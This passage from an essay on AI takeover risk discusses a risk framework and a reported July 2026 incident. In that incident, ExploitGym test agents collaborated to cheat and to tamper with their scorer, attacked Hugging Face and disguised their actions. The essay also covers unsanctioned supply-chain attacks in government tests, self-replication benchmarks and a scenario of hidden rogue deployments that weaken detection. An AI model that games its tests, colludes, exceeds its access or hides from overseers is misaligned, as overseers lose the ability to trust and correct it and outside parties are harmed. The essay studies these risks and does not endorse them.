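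Some LessWrong readers of Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* thought he had underestimated AI's effects. One doubted that anyone could be confident a bottleneck was unavoidable when AI might give the problem many times more thought than civilisation has given to any subject. Another expected humanlike robots alone to speed up experiments at least tenfold. Amodei had partly addressed this in a footnote, where he assumes that AI will probably help to build smarter AI, but that the effect will be smaller than people might imagine because the other limits will remain.

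The blog Noahpinion quotes François Chollet, who designs tests of AI's abilities, describing intelligence as a conversion ratio with a best possible value. He compares increasing it to making a ball rounder, which eventually makes little difference. He accepts that people have not reached that point and that machines will have advantages besides intelligence.

Amodei discusses the limits on what intelligence can achieve in curing diseases and reducing poverty, and those limits would apply differently to a takeover. He counts people as a limit partly because a well-behaved AI would respect their laws. A hostile AI would not wait for permission, although people would then oppose it. It would only have to finish before people responded, and committees act slowly. Hacking, fraud and persuasion need few slow experiments, so these limits would constrain an AI much less in gaining access than in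 building factories that run without people.

### One model in three settings

Intelligence has no special place in the framework that Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki propose in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a preprint of October 2026. For an AI acting on its own, they consider five properties of the system and its surroundings, along with the weakness of the safeguards against it:

- Capability (C) is skill at the tasks that matter in a particular scenario.
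- Autonomy (A) is how far the system chooses and carries out steps without anyone's approval.
- Access (X) is its channels to the outside world, including people who act on what it writes.
- Persistence (P) is how long its activity continues, whether through memory, scheduled work or an organisation's reliance on it.
- Strategic competence (S) is the ability to foresee how others will react and to adapt when a plan fails.
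- Weak safeguards (W) are failures of testing, monitoring, containment and government.

They combine these in the expression

risk = f(C, A, X, P, S, M, W)

where M is how far the system's behaviour departs from what its makers intended. The expression looks more exact than it is. Sienicki and Sienicki do not say what the function f is, and they give no scale for any of the factors. They do not assume that every factor must be high, or that raising one always raises the risk, since a more capable system might also be better at spotting faults. Nobody can calculate a probability from this. The framework is useful for finding the steps that a scenario leaves out.

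They think intelligence alone is not enough. To see why, suppose a model is excellent at balancing electricity supply and demand but makes a seriously harmful choice once in every 10,000 decisions.

1. In a sealed test, the model makes 10,000 decisions about an imaginary grid. On average one is harmful, and all it does is spoil a line in a file of results, which engineers can study.
2. With internet tools, the same model can send messages, run programs and rent computers. A harmful choice may now affect strangers. The company can still cancel the model's accounts, and the sites it contacts have defences of their own.
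3. With authority over a real grid, the model makes 10,000 decisions a day, so a harmful one comes up about once a day. If reviewers catch 99 per cent of these, one gets through every hundred days or so. If the reviewers are rushed and catch only half, one gets through every two days.

The model is equally intelligent in all three settings. When it controls the grid, it also has persistence, because a city that depends on it cannot simply switch it off. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that formal permission is only part of what matters. A model may have technical access that nobody meant to give it, and a human reviewer may have the right to refuse but lack the time or knowledge to use that right.

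An AI model that ran a power grid would still be a long way from a takeover. It could do great harm by blacking out a city, but it would gain no lasting power, and engineers would try to run the grid by hand. To keep control while people tried to take it back, the model would need strategic competence, which is one of the things people usually mean by intelligence. A clever enough model might also gain access by itself, by getting from a sealed test environment to the internet.

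The framework does not treat incentives separately. M measures whether a system's behaviour departs from its makers' wishes, but two systems with equally strange aims may act differently if one has a good peaceful option. Carlsmith's comparison of the value of an attack with that of the best alternative accounts for incentives and helps explain what happened in July.

### What made the July 2026 attack possible

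OpenAI and two research organisations published their findings on 26 August, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. METR's investigation gives the most detail about the agents' reasons. On 8 July OpenAI began launching tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to be isolated, on a test called ExploitGym. An agent had to break into a piece of software through a particular flaw and bring back a hidden string of characters as proof. The people who wrote the test had not realised that some tasks were impossible because the flaw did not allow a break-in.

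Agents with impossible tasks began to look for ways to cheat, and some found that they could leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task, but they did not use the method because they believed the automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify any agent that had cheated. So they set up projects to deceive or tamper with the scorer. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR thinks this was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, since the agents had no need to steal answers.

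The agents were wrong about the scorer. METR believes OpenAI had never put the check in place, so the answers the agents already had would have passed. They were capable enough to break into a well-known company but did not know how their own test was scored.

Access and joint action turned ordinary cheating into an attack on this scale. If the isolation had held, the same models would have cheated as a thousand separate agents. Working together, the agents reached goals that none could have reached alone. One agent acted as a coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those made while it was active. In a random sample of thirty agents, nine had received work that led back to it.

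Carlsmith's comparison fits the motive well. An agent that cares only about passing an impossible test gains nothing from honest work or from failed cheating, so any chance of cheating successfully is reason enough to try. If the same agent could pass honestly 70 per cent of the time, and failed cheating still gained it nothing, it would need a better than 70 per cent chance of cheating successfully. OpenAI could have removed much of the incentive to cheat by removing the broken tasks, without making the models less intelligent.

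Some behaviour does not fit this account of an agent out for its own score. Agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to help the group learn. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls this "peer altruism" in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), and says that agents often pressed one another to make such sacrifices. Karnofsky's argument about numbers requires AI systems to work for a common aim. In July, agents with separate tasks did so though nobody had planned it, but their aim was only to pass a test. One agent, however, judged the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage in the LessWrong copy of the METR investigation.

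The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. METR does not know why so many stopped at once. In the Sienickis' terms, the agents had the capability and the access, but they were limited by a lack of persistence and by mistaken beliefs about the scorer.

The investigators' evidence has limits too. They spent six days at OpenAI, studied about 1,300 very long records, and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI could remove information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text. In about 7 per cent of the records they checked, an agent had disguised what it was doing. The disguises they found were small, but better ones would have been harder to find.

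Other cases suggest that July was extreme but not unique. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of tests or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That count is little help in judging how common such behaviour is, because nobody has counted the occasions on which it could have happened. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 test runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce about 156,000 such actions, although tests may provoke more of them than ordinary work does.

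### Tests of separate capabilities

The July agents were strong at hacking. A takeover would also need other skills, and researchers have tested several of them separately.

AISI's tests suggest that hacking ability and the readiness to use it without permission can rise together. In September 2026 The Next Web reported on AISI's simulated trials of GPT-6 Astra in *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*. A supply-chain attack reaches its target through a supplier that the target trusts. With OpenAI's misuse filters switched off, Astra completed one that nobody had asked for, against targets outside its task, in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. These figures don't separate ability from willingness, because a model may fail to complete an attack through lack of skill or because it never tries. They also show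 what Astra did without one of its main safeguards.

An AI that meant to outlast its owners would also have to copy itself. Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues at AISI divided that job into twenty kinds of task in *RepliBench* (2025), such as renting computers, obtaining a model's weights and keeping copies running. On fifteen of the twenty, the best model succeeded more than half the time when it had ten attempts. That standard is less demanding than it may seem. If a model succeeds with probability q at each attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is

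1 − (1 − q)^10

which passes 50 per cent when q is only about 7 per cent. The models had most trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last. An identity check limits access, and a model can't get through one by thinking harder unless it also has a false identity or a person to help it. The models in these tests date from early 2025, and hacking ability has grown a great deal since then, so the results should not reassure anyone about current systems.

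An AI could get people to help it by persuading them. In a June 2026 preprint, *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. The preprint weakens the idea that human persuaders are close to the limit of persuasiveness, but it does not quite refute the prediction, because many people are glad to have given to charity. A takeover would require officials to give up control or keep a dangerous secret, even with colleagues and other AI systems there to warn them.

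Good written advice from an AI also doesn't automatically give people practical skill. A randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience a series of practical tasks. Some could use AI models and the rest had only the internet. Of those with AI, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the whole core series, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) of the others. With so few completions, the trial cannot rule out that AI gives moderate help. Participants probably lacked the practical experience they needed, which the models could describe but not supply. Later models may explain things better, and an AI that hired trained staff would avoid the problem.

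These results do not combine into a single score for dangerous ability, partly because each skill was measured in a different test, often with a different model. No result shows one system combining these skills over months while people try to stop it. Human helpers could do physical work for an AI, but it would need to find them, pay or persuade them, and keep them from talking.

### Motives from tasks and motives from stories

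The July agents need not have hated people or wanted to rule them to act as METR describes. Their reasoning was about flags, scorers and disqualification. One reader of *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* suggested that "rogue agency" might be the wrong description, because the agents were trying very hard to complete a task, and communicating, hiding information and influencing the scorer were useful ways to do it. This is instrumental convergence on a small scale, and it supports the reply to Zador and LeCun. It also supports Thorstad's caution, because the agents sought the access their task seemed to need, and the records show no plan to keep power after the test.

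Stories might also supply a motive through training data. Language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, including *The Terminator*, arguments about AI risk and a great deal of commentary on both. A model trained on many accounts of treacherous machines might learn that treachery is how an AI behaves. Yudkowsky warned that fiction distorts people's forecasts, but in this way it could also help make some of them come true.

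Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested the idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026). They trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied how much of the training text discussed AI behaving badly or well. More text about misaligned AI made the models choose misaligned actions more often in test scenarios, while more text about well-behaved AI reduced the rate of such choices from 45 to 9 per cent. Later training of the kind companies use to turn a raw model into an assistant weakened these effects but did not remove them.

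The experiment is good evidence that training text about AI can influence models. It is weaker evidence about novels and films, because the researchers added synthetic documents and did not test the effect of fiction separately. The models were also far smaller than leading ones, and choosing an action in a test scenario is easier than carrying out a plan. The result does suggest adding more examples of AI behaving well to the training text, as a simple precaution. Removing every depiction of hostile robots would be harder, and might leave a model worse at recognising the behaviour its makers want it to avoid.

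Impossible tasks and stories about rogue AI could also combine to lead an agent to cheat. The task gives the agent a reason to cheat, and the stories it has read may affect whether it thinks of cheating as something an AI would do. The impossible tasks are enough to explain why the cheating started, but we can't tell from METR's findings whether the stories contributed, because nobody ran the same test on models that had never read about rogue AI.

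### More than halfway to a takeover?

Cotra believes the July attack shows how a takeover could begin. She writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that, compared with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way" to a full AI takeover. The earlier cases typically involved single agents that altered a test or looked up an answer. In July, more than a thousand agents worked together on long projects and tried to hide what they had done.

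She expects the next stage to be a rogue deployment, meaning copies of an AI that run inside a company without the company's knowledge. She thinks that within six months leading agents will probably be able to set one up. The hidden copies could then weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the company and the development of later models. By then governments and armed forces might depend on those models too.

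Some of these steps need no effort from the AI, because companies already buy more computers and delegate more work for commercial reasons. The rogue group would still have to stay hidden for a long time and make sure that each new model joined it. The July agents' behavior does not show that AI can do either. Cotra points out that they were not trying to hide from human investigators, though she thinks they easily could have tried. But an attempt to hide could fail if the company was looking for the group or if a newer model reported it.

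One reader listed ways such a group might finally take over, such as a sudden coup by robots, a biological or nuclear threat, or an industry of its own, and thought most of them would not be available within six months. Another replied that Cotra's six months referred only to the hidden deployment. That seems to be the right reading, and it means that Cotra's "more than 50%" measures the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their aims and their willingness to deceive. AI advanced a lot on those measures in half a year, but much less on the requirements RAND lists for extinction, because the agents controlled no weapons or factories, could not keep themselves running and had no wish to kill anyone.

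The attack is therefore strong evidence for one part of Karnofsky's argument, that AI systems below superintelligence can act together against the wishes of the people who run them. It provides little evidence about whether they could keep power afterwards. The July agents ran on computers that OpenAI was paying for, and their part in the attack ended when their runs did. A hidden deployment would have no such end date, so its duration would depend on whether anyone found it.
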